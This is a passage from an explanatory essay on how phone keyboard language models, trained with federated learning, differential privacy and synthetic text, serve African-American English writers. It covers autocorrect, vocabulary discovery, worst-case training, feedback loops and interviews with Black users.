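3. Each phone sends back the change, meaning the difference between its new parameters and the old ones.
4. The server averages the changes and adds the result to the shared model.

If G is the shared model, L_i the version trained on phone i, m the number of phones and η a step size, the server computes

new G = G + (η/m) Σ (L_i − G)

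Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that they used at least 6,500 phones per training round, for between 430 and 3,600 rounds.

Like average-loss training, this favours the majority, but it counts phones rather than words. Suppose 130 of the 6,500 phones (2%) belong to AAE writers. Each of these phones raises the score of "be" after "she" by 1, and each of the others lowers it by 0.05. The changes add up to 130 − 318.5 = −188.5, so the score falls, even though each AAE writer's phone changed it 20 times as much as each of the others.

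Not every phone takes part in training. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, analyzed the training of a Japanese model. Over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, meaning plugged in, on Wi-Fi and sufficiently charged. Only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. Phones that were available more often were more likely to be chosen, so people without Wi-Fi at home were probably underrepresented, though the paper doesn't break the phones down by type of owner.

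Google has now replaced this system. Phones upload their training text encrypted, and servers train the model inside trusted execution environments. These are sealed hardware that decrypts the text only for programs Google has published in advance. For the Japanese model, the new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all equally. This should reduce any bias towards phones that are often available.

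### Caps and noise

Typed text can be exposed even when it stays on the phone. *Two Models are Better than One* describes attacks that recover the words a person typed, and their order, from the model updates the phone sends back.

Gboard therefore adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result. Adding or removing that person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny allowance. If ε is ln 3, for example, the factor is 3. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

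To meet this limit, the software shrinks any phone's change that exceeds a set size, and adds enough random noise to the total to hide whether any one phone took part.

Suppose there are 10,000 users, each user's contribution is capped at 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. If 10% of users type a word, their contributions can total up to 1,000, which the noise barely affects. If only 0.1% type it, or ten people, the total can be at most 10. About one time in six, the noise will push that total below zero, which makes the word less probable.

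The noise depends on the cap and does not grow with the number of users. With ten million users, the word used by 0.1% of them could contribute 10,000 units against the same noise of 10. Training over many rounds also helps, because random noise partly cancels while a consistent signal adds up. Xu and colleagues estimated that 13 to 15 million phones were available for training US English models. So noise is a serious problem for a variety with a few thousand users, but much less of one for the common words of AAE, which has millions of speakers.

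The cap is a bigger worry, because adding users does not remove its effect. When a model predicts someone's text badly, training on that text tends to produce a large change to the model. If an SAE writer's change has size 1 and an AAE writer's has size 4, a cap of 1 leaves the first alone and removes three quarters of the second. Without the cap, the larger change would partly make up for the smaller number of AAE writers.

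### The uneven cost of privacy

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed how this can hurt small groups. In one experiment, they trained a model to read handwritten digits but kept only 500 of the 5,851 examples of "8". Without privacy protection, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. Either the cap or the noise alone reduced accuracy on 8s to 93%. Together they reduced it to 77%, while accuracy on 2s was still 98%.

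The researchers also trained models to classify 60,000 SAE and 1,000 AAE tweets as positive or negative. All the models classified the SAE tweets almost perfectly, but the private ones lost much more accuracy on AAE. To speed up training, the researchers had added an emoji to about 90% of the tweets, and each emoji revealed both the sentiment and the dialect. A model could do well just by learning the emojis, and those for AAE appeared in only about 900 tweets. The test therefore shows that private training is bad at learning rare signals, but it is weak evidence about how well the models learn AAE grammar.

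Their simulation of federated learning is closer to how a phone keyboard learns. It used Reddit posts by 80,000 people, and both the private and the ordinary models predicted about 18% of words correctly. The private models used a narrower range of words. Compared with the ordinary models, they were less accurate for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about as accurate for people with larger vocabularies, and much more accurate for people with tiny ones. Two models with the same average accuracy can therefore work well for different people.

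Later research has mostly confirmed that private training can hurt small groups, though it does not always do so. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested private training on six datasets of tables and images, and the accuracy gap between groups widened significantly on four. Choosing training settings for the private models narrowed the gap on three datasets, but removed the extra disparity on only one. The paper also tested a repair that scales all changes down together, whereas the standard method shrinks only the large ones. When both methods were tuned, the repair narrowed the gap on only two datasets. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) found that underrepresented groups sometimes, but not always, lose more in private image generation.

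Training a model on public data first seems to help limit accuracy gaps between groups. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports that private image classifiers trained this way had gaps similar to those of equally accurate non-private classifiers. Gboard's models also start from public text, but that text may contain too little AAE for AAE writers to benefit as much.

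Evidence on how differential privacy affects bias in language models is mixed. *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (2024) found that private training increased bias in hate-speech detection. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, found that VaultGemma, a privately trained model, favoured stereotyped sentences less than similar models did but was not reliably less biased on other tasks. Neither study measured how well a model predicts AAE.

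In Gboard's own tests, private training had little effect on average performance. In Xu and colleagues' live test, it improved the accuracy of US English next-word predictions by only 0.1% to 0.2%. Daly and colleagues later gave 3.5 million phones a model with stronger privacy and found no meaningful change in typing speed or in how often people modified words. But a small group could do worse without changing averages like these much. If 1% of users typed 5% more slowly, average speed would fall by only about 0.05%.

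### Practice text written by large models

Gboard's small models learn from public text before they learn from users. In 2023 this text was a multilingual version of C4, the web collection in which AAE is scarce. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes a newer approach, in which large language models turn web articles into phone conversations or invent chats, for example between family members. Pretraining on this text gave next-word accuracy 22.8% higher, in relative terms, than pretraining on web text, but the advantage was slight once the models had also trained on users' typing.

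Large language models tend to use fewer AAE features than people do, even when continuing an AAE conversation. The chats they generate therefore probably contain little AAE unless the prompts specify it, and Xu and Zhang's sample prompts do not. Later training on real typing still improves the keyboard models significantly, so it may make up for some of the missing AAE.

Apple uses invented emails to improve email summaries and writing tools in Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. It sends numerical descriptions of these emails to the devices of users who have opted in. Each device compares them with a few of the owner's recent emails and reports the closest match, with noise added. Apple then uses the most common matches to produce training or test data. If all the invented emails are in SAE, an AAE writer's device can only pick an SAE email on a similar topic, so the resulting data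 contains no AAE.

### Getting into the dictionary

A word must also be in the keyboard's vocabulary. In 2023, Gboard's next-word models had vocabularies of about 10,000 to 20,000 words, and the models that re-rank candidates during typing had about 30,000.

Experts can supply missing words. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes how Google improved its Spanish dictionary with Spain's royal language academy. The additions included verb forms specific to Spain, such as "cuidáis", and the share of typed words missing from the vocabulary fell by 7.3%. AAE has no equivalent academy, but linguists who study it could provide a similar list.

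Google also looks for missing words in what people type. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard*, used a method that builds words one letter at a time. A group of phones sends noisy votes for common beginnings of missing words. The server keeps the most popular beginnings, and another group votes on the next letter. Votes from people who type "finna", "fitna" and "fixna" all count toward "fi" but split at the third letter.

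The search involved 15 million US English users, and the words it found accounted for 16.8% of all uses of missing words. They included "srry" and "yayyy", so an unusual spelling does not by itself prevent a word from being found.

That method took weeks and often failed for languages with few users. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes a replacement that counts missing words inside sealed hardware, adds noise to the counts and keeps only words whose counts exceed a threshold. The new method found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

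A threshold still penalises words with several spellings. If the threshold were 100 users and 240 people used a word in four equally common spellings, each spelling would have about 60 users and none would pass. "Finna" surely has enough users to pass, so the threshold is more likely to exclude new or regional AAE words. Even when a word passes, a developer may decide it is a typo.

### Autocorrect and blocked words

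Autocorrect can change a word even when it is in the keyboard's dictionary. On a standard keyboard, "f" is next to "g" and "i" is next to "o", so "finna" is two small slips away from "gonna". Suppose someone types "I'm finna" and hits every key correctly. In this invented example, the taps fit "finna" with a score of 0.5 and "gonna" with a score of 0.005. If the language model gives "finna" a probability of 0.00001 and "gonna" 0.02, multiplying each word's score by its probability favours "gonna" by 20 to 1. If the model gave "finna" 0.001 instead, the result would favour "finna" by 5 to 1. A real keyboard may also have rules against changing known words.

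According to Daly and colleagues, the same Gboard decoder handles autocorrection, word completion and next-word prediction. A model that assigns too low a probability to an AAE word can therefore make all three worse.

Proofreading tools can also treat AAE grammar as a mistake. To train Gboard's proofreader, Google had its Gemini model insert "common grammatical errors" into sentences and used the original sentences as the corrections. Xu and Zhang don't list these errors, but if double negatives or a missing "is" are among them, the proofreader will learn to turn AAE into SAE.

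Keyboard makers also block offensive words from suggestions. If they block a reclaimed slur, the writer will never see it suggested, even if the model predicts it perfectly. People who use the word then have to press a few more keys, but there is a good reason to block it, since other people would be upset to see it suggested.

### What the phone learns from its owner

A keyboard's personal dictionary avoids many of these obstacles. Apple told a Canadian parliamentary committee that its keyboard learns from a user on the device and that this information stays there (openparliament.ca). The keyboard doesn't have to average one person's typing with other people's, so it can learn a word even if only one person uses it. After someone has typed "finna" a few times, their phone can offer it as a completion and stop correcting it.

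Personal learning helps less with grammar. Every word in "She be telling people she eight" is in the dictionary, so the phone has to learn which words its owner puts together. Someone who types 300 words a day and uses habitual "be" once per 1,000 words gives the phone only nine examples a month, spread over "she be", "they be" and other combinations.

Even a little personal data can change the suggestions if the keyboard gives it enough weight. Suppose "be" has a probability of 0.001 after "she" in the shared model and 0.3 in the owner's history. If the keyboard gives the history a weight of 20%, the combined probability is about 0.06, which might be enough for the third suggestion slot. A personal dictionary can probably close most of the accuracy gap for distinctive words that a writer uses often, but only part of the gap in grammar. It doesn't help on a new phone until it has learned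 or copied the owner's habits. And if the owner lets autocorrect change "finna" to "gonna", the phone may learn the wrong word.

*Federated Reconstruction* (2021) proposes that each phone keep its own numerical representations of words outside the shared vocabulary, while the rest of the model learns from all users. A model could then treat "finna" as a word with its own pattern of use instead of as an unknown symbol. The researchers tested next-word prediction on posts from Stack Overflow, a programming site, not on AAE.

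### Results by country, not by dialect

Google trains separate Gboard models for different languages and countries. Xu and colleagues report results for US, British and Indian English, and for Spanish in Spain, Mexico and Argentina. The smallest group, users of Portuguese in Portugal, had an estimated 830,000 phones, and the new private model was still 7.8% more accurate than the older counting model. AAE has more speakers than that, enough for Google to tune a model to them. But Google groups phones by language and location, so AAE writers share a model with everyone else who types US English.

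Neither Xu and colleagues nor Daly and colleagues report accuracy by dialect within a country, nor does Apple's account of its email tools. This is hard to measure because the companies don't know who writes AAE and have designed their systems so that staff can't read what people type. But Google's new system can run evaluations as well as training. Inside the sealed hardware, a published program could pick out messages with AAE features, measure how well the model predicts them, and release only a noisy average.

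## Does the gap grow as dissatisfied users leave, and can training prevent it?

Keyboard makers train each new model partly on text from people who use the current one. If poor suggestions drive AAE writers away, the next model is trained on less AAE, its suggestions for AAE get worse, and more AAE writers may leave. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification. In 2018 they showed that average-loss training can start this loop, proposed worst-case training to prevent it, and tested both methods on an auto-complete task. Their mathematics assumes that people react to bad suggestions in a particular way, which may not be true of people using phone keyboards.

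### Who is left for the next round

In their model, time passes in rounds. Everyone uses the current system, some people leave, newcomers arrive, and the developer trains the next system on whoever is there. For each group k,

next users = current users × ν(R_k) + b_k

where R_k is again the group's average loss, b_k is its number of newcomers per round, and ν is the retention function, which gives the share of users who stay at a given loss. The higher the loss, the smaller that share.

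A group's size stops changing when newcomers replace the people who leave. If b_k people join each round and a fraction ν of existing users stay, this happens at b_k / (1 − ν) users. With 1,000 newcomers per round, a group with 70% retention settles at about 3,300 users and one with 85% retention at about 6,700, so a modest difference in retention can double a group's size.

A fixed point is a state in which no group's size changes. It is stable if small disturbances die out, like a nudge to a marble at the bottom of a bowl, and unstable if they grow, like a nudge to a marble balanced on an upturned bowl. The number of users always varies a little by chance, so a system won't stay at an unstable fixed point for long, however fair that point is.

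### A small imbalance that grows

Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single number to two groups, one at −1 and the other at 1. The loss is the squared distance, and the share of users who stay is e^(−loss). If the groups are equally large, training on average loss chooses 0. Everyone then has a loss of 1, about 37% of each group stays, and the system is at a fair fixed point.

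This point is stable only if the sensitivity of the groups' losses to a change in the mix of groups is below a threshold, above which imbalances grow. For two equal groups, the threshold is 2(1 − ν) divided by the steepness of the retention function. In this example, the threshold is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4, and the sensitivity is 4, so the fair point is unstable.

Tracking a small imbalance through one round gives the same result. Suppose the group at −1 is larger than its fixed-point size by a small fraction ε, and the other group is smaller by the same fraction. The best single number moves to −ε. The larger group's loss falls to about 1 − 2ε, which multiplies its retention by about 1 + 2ε. The group was already 1 + ε times its fixed-point size, so the number who stay is about 1 + 3ε times the fixed-point number. Only 37% of users stay, and newcomers arrive in equal numbers, so the next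 round's imbalance is 0.37 × 3ε, or about 1.1ε, which is growth of about 10% per round.

Larger imbalances grow too. If the groups start with 1,800 and 1,200 users and each gains 1,000 newcomers per round, the smaller group's share falls from 40% to 29% after ten rounds and to 15% after twenty. Its loss doubles from 1.44 to 2.89, but the average loss over all users falls from 0.96 to 0.51 because the well-served group makes up a growing share of users. A developer who watched only the average would think the system was improving.

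*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this a sampling feedback loop and gives the example of a speech recogniser that non-native speakers stop using. The developer then receives recordings only from native speakers, so the problem becomes hard to detect.

Average-loss training doesn't always amplify disparities. Suppose 85% of users stay when their loss is 1, and each additional unit of loss lowers that share by five percentage points. The second quantity is 2 × 0.15/0.05 = 6, which is more than 4, so small imbalances shrink. But if the loss is distance instead of squared distance, no retention function can make the fair point stable, because the best number jumps to −1 or 1 at the slightest imbalance.

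*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) proves that a similar loop can reinforce itself in systems that make yes-or-no decisions. It covers people who leave because of errors or because the system treats members of their own group unequally.

AAE writers start as a minority, and their share could fall further as dissatisfied users leave, but newcomers limit the fall. If AAE writers are 10% of newcomers, and 70% of AAE writers stay each round compared with 90% of SAE writers, the AAE share settles at about 3.6% rather than falling to zero.

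### Training on the highest losses

The version of worst-case training that Hashimoto and colleagues use, a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), sets a threshold η and minimises the average of

(loss − η)²

with every example below the threshold counting as zero. If η is 2 nats, examples with losses of 1, 3 and 5 nats contribute 0, 1 and 9. A slight reduction in the 5-nat loss counts three times as much as the same reduction in the 3-nat loss, and a reduction in the 1-nat loss counts for nothing.

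The method needs no group labels, only an estimate of α, the smallest share of users that a group might have. Let M be the average of the squared excess over all examples. Even if all of the excess came from one group, that group's own average could be at most M/α, because it supplies at least a share α of the examples. And since an average is never larger than the square root of the average square,

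R_k ≤ η + √(M/α)

The right-hand side does not depend on who belongs to which group, so a developer who reduces it limits the loss of every group with a share of at least α, including groups nobody thought to look for. With η = 2, M = 0.1 and α = 10%, no such group can have an average loss above 3 nats.

Hashimoto and colleagues derive a similar bound differently. They minimise the loss under the worst reweighting of the data that stays within a set distance of the original. Giving a group's members a weight of 1/α and everyone else zero is one such reweighting, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as that group's loss. Their formula has a larger multiplier than the one above, so its guarantee is weaker for the same M.

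The guarantee weakens quickly as groups get smaller. With the same η and M but a share of 0.2%, near the top of the range for AAE in open web collections, the limit on the loss is about 9 nats. A model with that loss typically gives the correct word a probability of about one in 9,000, so the guarantee would be practically useless.

The researchers also give a condition under which a group's share of users stays above a chosen minimum in every round. For example, if AAE writers are 10% of newcomers and no group's retention exceeds 90%, their share stays above a 5% minimum as long as at least 80% of them stay each round. Worst-case training helps by limiting the loss that would drive them away, but it can't help a group whose members never start using the system. The researchers acknowledge the condition is hard to check in practice.

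Both methods were tested in a simulation with a simple classifier and two groups that started at equal size. With average-loss training, accuracy for the group that became the minority fell quickly after about 300 rounds in most runs. With worst-case training, accuracy for that group stayed at about 80%, and it was still 75% when the group's share had fallen to 1%.

### The cost to the majority

Lowering the loss for the group with the highest loss can raise it for everyone else. The table uses the invented "is/be" example again, with AAE making up 10% of the text, and compares three aims for a model that can't distinguish the dialects. For simplicity, the last two aims assume that the developer knows each writer's group.

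| Aim | Probability of "is" | SAE loss | AAE loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 0.895 | 0.218 | 1.397 | 0.336 |
| Lowest worst-group loss | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Lowest worst-group avoidable loss | 0.703 | 0.395 | 0.870 | 0.443 |

The second aim halves the AAE loss but more than triples the SAE loss, and the average loss doubles. Part of the increase in SAE loss does very little for AAE writers, because 0.673 nats of their loss is unavoidable. Lowering the probability of "is" from 0.70 to 0.50 raises the loss by 0.30 nats for SAE writers and lowers it by 0.18 nats for AAE writers, and there are nine times as many SAE writers.

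The third aim is to subtract the loss that no model could avoid and then protect the group with the most avoidable loss. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) proposed this correction in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. They found that without it, training on news and restaurant reviews concentrated almost entirely on the news, which is harder for any model to predict. They estimated the unavoidable loss for each kind of text with a separate bigram model.

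None of the three aims makes "be" the most probable word. When the context doesn't reveal the dialect, worst-case training can only divide the loss differently between the groups. It can help more when the context does identify AAE but the model hasn't learned to use that information, because giving AAE text more weight can then improve predictions for AAE writers while worsening them less for others.

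### Minorities and noise

The bound is tight when everyone in a group has the same loss, but loose when a well-served group contains some examples with very high losses. Suppose 80% of messages are ordinary SAE with a loss of 3 nats, 10% are AAE with a loss of 5, and 10% are SAE full of typing errors, with a loss of 9. If the threshold is 4, each message full of errors contributes 25 and each AAE message contributes 1. The typing errors will then dominate training, which is bad for both AAE and SAE writers.

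Even clean text can cause this problem if each word counts as a separate example. In the "is/be" example, the high-loss cases are those where the writer chose "be", and 43% of them come from SAE writers, so giving these cases extra weight favors a rare word rather than a rare dialect.

Oren and colleagues trained a neural language model only on Yelp restaurant reviews, and it had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When they kept the same number of reviews but added enough news to make reviews only 10% of the training text, perplexity rose to 43. Worst-case training on individual sentences gave far worse results, with perplexity above 80, because the hardest sentences were often disfluent ones that resembled no real use of the language.

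Results improved when software sorted the sentences into ten topics and training protected the worst-served topics. Combined with the correction for unavoidable loss, this method reduced perplexity on the reviews by 5.5 points compared with average-loss training. It also reduced perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training text.

Grouping text by topic would probably not isolate AAE, since an AAE message about food would be grouped with SAE messages about food. A developer could group by dialect instead, perhaps with the Twitter model that Blodgett and colleagues built, but would then depend on the imperfect dialect labels that worst-case training was supposed to make unnecessary.

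Noisy data also harms worst-case training outside language tasks. *DORO* (2021) tested two forms of this training, including the kind used by Hashimoto and colleagues, on COMPAS, a collection of US criminal records. Performance was poor and unstable until the researchers removed the outliers, and it worsened again when they flipped 20% of the labels. *Contextures* (2025), a thesis presenting the same experiment, divides the people into four groups by race and sex. On the original data, both methods were less accurate than average-loss training, even for the worst-served group.

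*DORO*'s remedy is to ignore a fraction of the examples with the highest losses. This makes sense for mislabeled examples but is risky for dialects, because a message with several rare AAE spellings may have as high a loss as a garbled one. Hashimoto and colleagues had already noted that high-loss noise can resemble a minority group, and left open whether any method could ignore noise and still protect unknown groups.

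### A thousand people retyping tweets

For their auto-complete experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues used tweets from the TwitterAAE corpus. They made five training sets of 366,361 tweets each, in which AAE tweets made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the total. On each set they trained two bigram models, one with average-loss training and one with worst-case training.

They then had 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk try the systems, 50 for each combination of system and dialect. Each worker retyped ten tweets, either all AAE or all SAE, by clicking an on-screen keyboard with a mouse. Suggestions appeared in a drop-down menu. Afterwards, workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The share who said yes served as the retention rate.

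Retraining a live system over many rounds would have been too expensive, so the researchers simulated the rounds. They fitted curves to the survey results at the five AAE shares and used the curves in the retention formula. In the simulation, worst-case training raised the AAE group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Satisfaction and retention in the SAE group fell only slightly.

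If those retention rates held indefinitely, the AAE group would settle at twice as many users under worst-case training. But this projection relies on what people said in a survey they would do, and they may not do it. Using a system's suggestions is also different from keeping the system.

The "AAE users" were also people given AAE tweets to copy, not people selected because they write AAE. Copying may make suggestions seem more useful than they would be in ordinary writing. Someone who doesn't know the spelling "talmbout" has to check it letter by letter, so a correct suggestion saves them more effort than it would save someone who uses the word daily. Clicking with a mouse is also slow, so each letter skipped saves more time.

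The paper is also unclear about what the satisfaction scores measure. Its appendix describes them in one place as happiness with the paid task and in another as satisfaction with the suggestions. If they measure happiness with the task, the pay and the clumsy keyboard may have influenced them.

The simulation adds further uncertainty. The researchers used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can only rise or only fall, so they could have found that a larger AAE share made no difference to AAE users, but not that it made them less satisfied. They also had no measurements below an AAE share of 10%, so the experiment provides little evidence about text in which AAE is as scarce as it is on the web. With 50 people per combination, a difference of 0.15 between two retention rates has a standard error of about 0.08, although fitting a curve to all five shares may reduce this somewhat.

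Workers who retyped the same dialect used the same interface and tweets from the same pool, so any real difference between them is most likely due to the training method. The experiment is modest evidence that worst-case training can make suggestions for AAE text more useful, but much weaker evidence that AAE writers would leave without it.

The workers' comments also suggest that loss may not predict well whether people stay. The workers seemed to value completions of slang more than completions of common words. A model that predicts "the" slightly better and "talmbout" much worse might have a lower average loss and still annoy its users more.

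### Leaving a keyboard or ignoring it

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) note in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* that suggestions are on by default on both Android phones and iPhones. Someone who gets bad suggestions can keep using the keyboard and turn the suggestions off or, more easily, stop looking at them.

People seem to ignore bad suggestions. In *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption*, Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021) gave 36 people suggestions that could save at most 10%, 50% or 90% of their keystrokes. On phones and tablets, people used fewer than 0.5 suggestions per phrase at the lowest accuracy and more than 3.3 at the highest. Satisfaction also depended strongly on accuracy, but typing speed improved only slightly, and only at the highest accuracy. Participants had to use the keyboard provided, so the experiment could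 not show whether anyone would have switched to another.

Even people who gain little from suggestions may keep using them. *Typing Behavior is About More than Speed* (2023) analysed 15,162 mobile users and found that slower typists used suggestions more often, although this slowed them down. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (Li and Feit, 2026) found that, in simulated phone typing, higher accuracy increased use but could also lead to overreliance. Accuracies of around 60% to 70% gave the best balance.

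Gboard learns from what people type, so an AAE writer who ignores its suggestions and types "finna" by hand still adds the word to the training text. As long as that person keeps using the keyboard and writing AAE, the AAE share of that text doesn't fall. The loop could still occur in a system that learns mainly from accepted suggestions, or in an optional writing tool that people can easily abandon.

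But even with optional tools, dissatisfaction doesn't always make people leave. Many of the Black American participants in *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) kept using AI writing tools that frustrated them because they had no better alternative. In a survey of 1,458 US teenagers in autumn 2025, Pew Research Center found that Black and Hispanic teens were more likely than White teens to use chatbots for help with schoolwork and for summarising or creating content. Pew didn't ask about dialect, and chatbots differ from keyboard auto-complete, but the result doesn't suggest that Black teenagers are abandoning AI tools.

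AAE's share of the training text can also shrink without any users leaving. Suppose AAE writers are 10% of users and use AAE in half of their messages, so that it makes up 5% of the text. If they start using it in only 40% of their messages, because SAE is easier to type or draws fewer corrections, the share falls to 4%. People do adapt to systems that work badly for them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes research by Mengesha and colleagues in which failures of voice assistants influenced how AAE speakers adapted to the technology. The retention formula doesn't account for this possibility because it counts people, not the dialect in which they write.

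### Later work on worst-case training

Worst-case training has become common in research on language models, but mostly with labelled groups. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists applications such as choosing how much pretraining text to take from each source and adapting models to the preferences of different groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses levels of difficulty as its groups. *RobustDebias* (2026) groups sentences by whether they mention subjects such as gender or religion, and none of the groups in these three examples is a dialect.

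Training can still go wrong when examples have group labels. *STaR-DRO* (2026) explains that each training step uses only a small batch of examples, so a group's estimated loss can vary widely between steps. The group weights then swing back and forth, which makes training unstable. The usual method also lowers the relative weight of groups on which the model already does well, which can make it perform worse on them.

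The closest test to the AAE problem may be *On Language Models for Creoles* (2021), which compared average-loss and worst-case training for languages including Nigerian Pidgin. Where the training text mixed several languages, it grouped sentences by source. Average-loss training performed better, so worst-case training may not help even when the group labels are reasonable. *CTC-DRO* (2025) adapts worst-case training to reduce gaps between languages in speech recognition, where the developer normally knows the language of each recording. AAE and SAE are harder to separate because the same person may use both in one message.

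Researchers have done less to test the feedback loop. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) extends the theory to models that change the data they later learn from. No published study appears to have followed AAE writers through successive versions of an auto-complete product. A keyboard company could do so by recording how often people turn suggestions off after an update.

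### A loop without departing users

Recent experiments have focused on a different feedback loop, in which models are trained on text generated by earlier models. This matters for keyboards because Gboard's small models are now trained on conversations written by large language models, which tend to produce less AAE than people do.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model on biographies it had generated. In one version, where each generated biography began with a few words from a real one, a measure of social bias doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 over five rounds. Perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6, but this is weak evidence that the model got better, because the researchers measured it on each round's generated text, which had probably become more predictable.

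Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before ordinary measures reveal a problem. The first round supports this, since the bias score rose to 0.65 while the score on a general-knowledge test barely changed. Other measures of bias were less consistent. For example, the model's preference for stereotyped sentences was slightly lower after five rounds than at the start. The experiment was also about gender and occupation, not dialect.

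The main danger for dialects is that rare forms disappear. A model produces uncommon words and constructions less reliably than common ones, so each generation of training text may contain fewer of them. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) points out that these forms often make a dialect distinctive. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) relays an argument that marginalised communities may therefore suffer earlier and more severely than others.

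Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier studies in which enough human-written text prevented or reduced this kind of decline. Text typed by real users should similarly protect Gboard's models, as long as that text still includes AAE.

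## What do the suggestions do to writers and to public writing?

Black Americans who use writing tools report retyping words that autocorrect changed, and feeling hurt when software marks their names or expressions as errors. Many also value the same tools for professional writing. Some researchers argue that such tools push public writing towards SAE and so help to keep AAE speakers at a disadvantage. Experiments support one part of this argument, that suggestions change what people write, but apparently nobody has run one with AAE writers.

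### What Black users report

For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Jeffrey Basoah and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans about autocorrect, grammar checkers, predictive text and ChatGPT. Each participant also spent three minutes typing gossip in Google Docs, as if texting a best friend. The interviewer then had ChatGPT continue the story in the same style and discussed the results with the participant.

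Participants described autocorrect changing their messages to friends and family until the messages made no sense. One expected software to suggest "flake" for "fleek" (as in "on fleek", meaning perfect) because "it wasn't built for us". Two said that a new phone suits what a white person would say better than what a Black person would. Another had tried to teach her phone her own words, but it kept changing them, so personal dictionaries evidently don't always solve this problem.

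Several people had seen their own names, or other Black people's names, underlined in red. A name is the same in AAE and SAE, so this isn't strictly a dialect problem, but the cause is probably similar, in that the dictionary lacks words its makers rarely came across. These corrections cause a kind of harm that keystroke savings can't measure. One woman hated the red line and said it made her self-conscious about words she knew were right. Another said that such corrections make people feel they don't know how to talk properly.

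The participants still used AAE and tended to blame the software rather than their own language. Many also praised the tools for making their writing look professional. One thought a text generator could help an applicant get past automated screening. Another said she used Grammarly to sound more intelligent, which to her also meant sounding like a white American. The tools' leaning towards SAE therefore helps in a job application, though it is a nuisance in a message to a friend.

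In the summer of 2021, Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues interviewed 19 AAE speakers aged 22 to 59 for *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies’ Performance Disparities* (2024). One participant had switched auto-correct off for text messages but loved it in email and Microsoft Word. Another asked why Grammarly treats AAE as a typo, adding "I meant what I said."

Most of these interviews concerned voice assistants and speech recognition. Participants corrected transcripts by hand, changed their voices to sound whiter, or asked a relative to talk to the device for them. Cunningham and colleagues call this "invisible labor", because a system's error rate doesn't include the work people do to avoid or repair errors. Likewise, someone who types "gonna" because the phone keeps rejecting "finna" produces no error for a developer to count.

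### How far 13 or 19 interviews can go

Small samples are useful for uncovering problems but not for measuring how common they are. If 20% of Black users had a particular problem, a random sample of 13 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But if ten of the 13 reported it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 95%.

These samples weren't random, either. Basoah and colleagues recruited through the lead researcher's social media accounts, large group chats and university Slack channels. Of 172 people who answered a screening survey, 71 qualified and 13 completed the study. Twelve of the 13 were under 35, and at least six were graduate students. Cunningham's team recruited partly through a large technology company's internal message boards. People recruited in these ways probably write more formal email than most people do, and may value help with SAE more.

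The interviewers in the first study also asked people to describe Black American culture before asking how well the tools fitted it, which may have brought cultural complaints to mind. The study included only people who had already used such tools, so it provides little evidence about people who avoid them.

Neither study interviewed white users for comparison. Autocorrect annoys plenty of people who type slang, and the interviews can't show how much more often it annoys AAE writers. The interviews are better evidence of what the errors mean to people. For example, a red line under a surname could make someone feel they don't belong, which a developer would have no reason to guess from accuracy figures alone.

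### From private typing to public writing

The larger claim is that unequal prediction reproduces inequality in public discourse. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. Writing in AAE takes more effort than writing in SAE.
2. Writers therefore accept standard wording that they would not otherwise have used.
3. Less AAE appears in public.
4. SAE comes to look even more normal, and AAE more like a mistake.
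5. Later models learn from this text and predict AAE less well.

*Predictive Text Biases Writers*, a set of slides by Arnold on his experiments, offers some precedent by tracing a shorter chain of this kind in restaurant reviews. Yelp reviews are mostly positive, but even when Arnold trained a model on equal numbers of reviews with each star rating, readers judged its suggested phrases more positive than what the reviewers had written. He then gave 38 people suggestions that he had slanted positive or negative, and the slant affected what they said about the restaurants, not just how they phrased it. So a bias can pass from suggestions into writing, but dialect may not behave like sentiment, since people may hold on to their way of talking more firmly than to their opinion of a meal.

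### Does AAE take more effort?

Automatic corrections almost certainly make extra work for writers of African-American English on some words, since the interviewees describe going back to undo them. But without a published test of a commercial keyboard, the amount of extra work is unknown.

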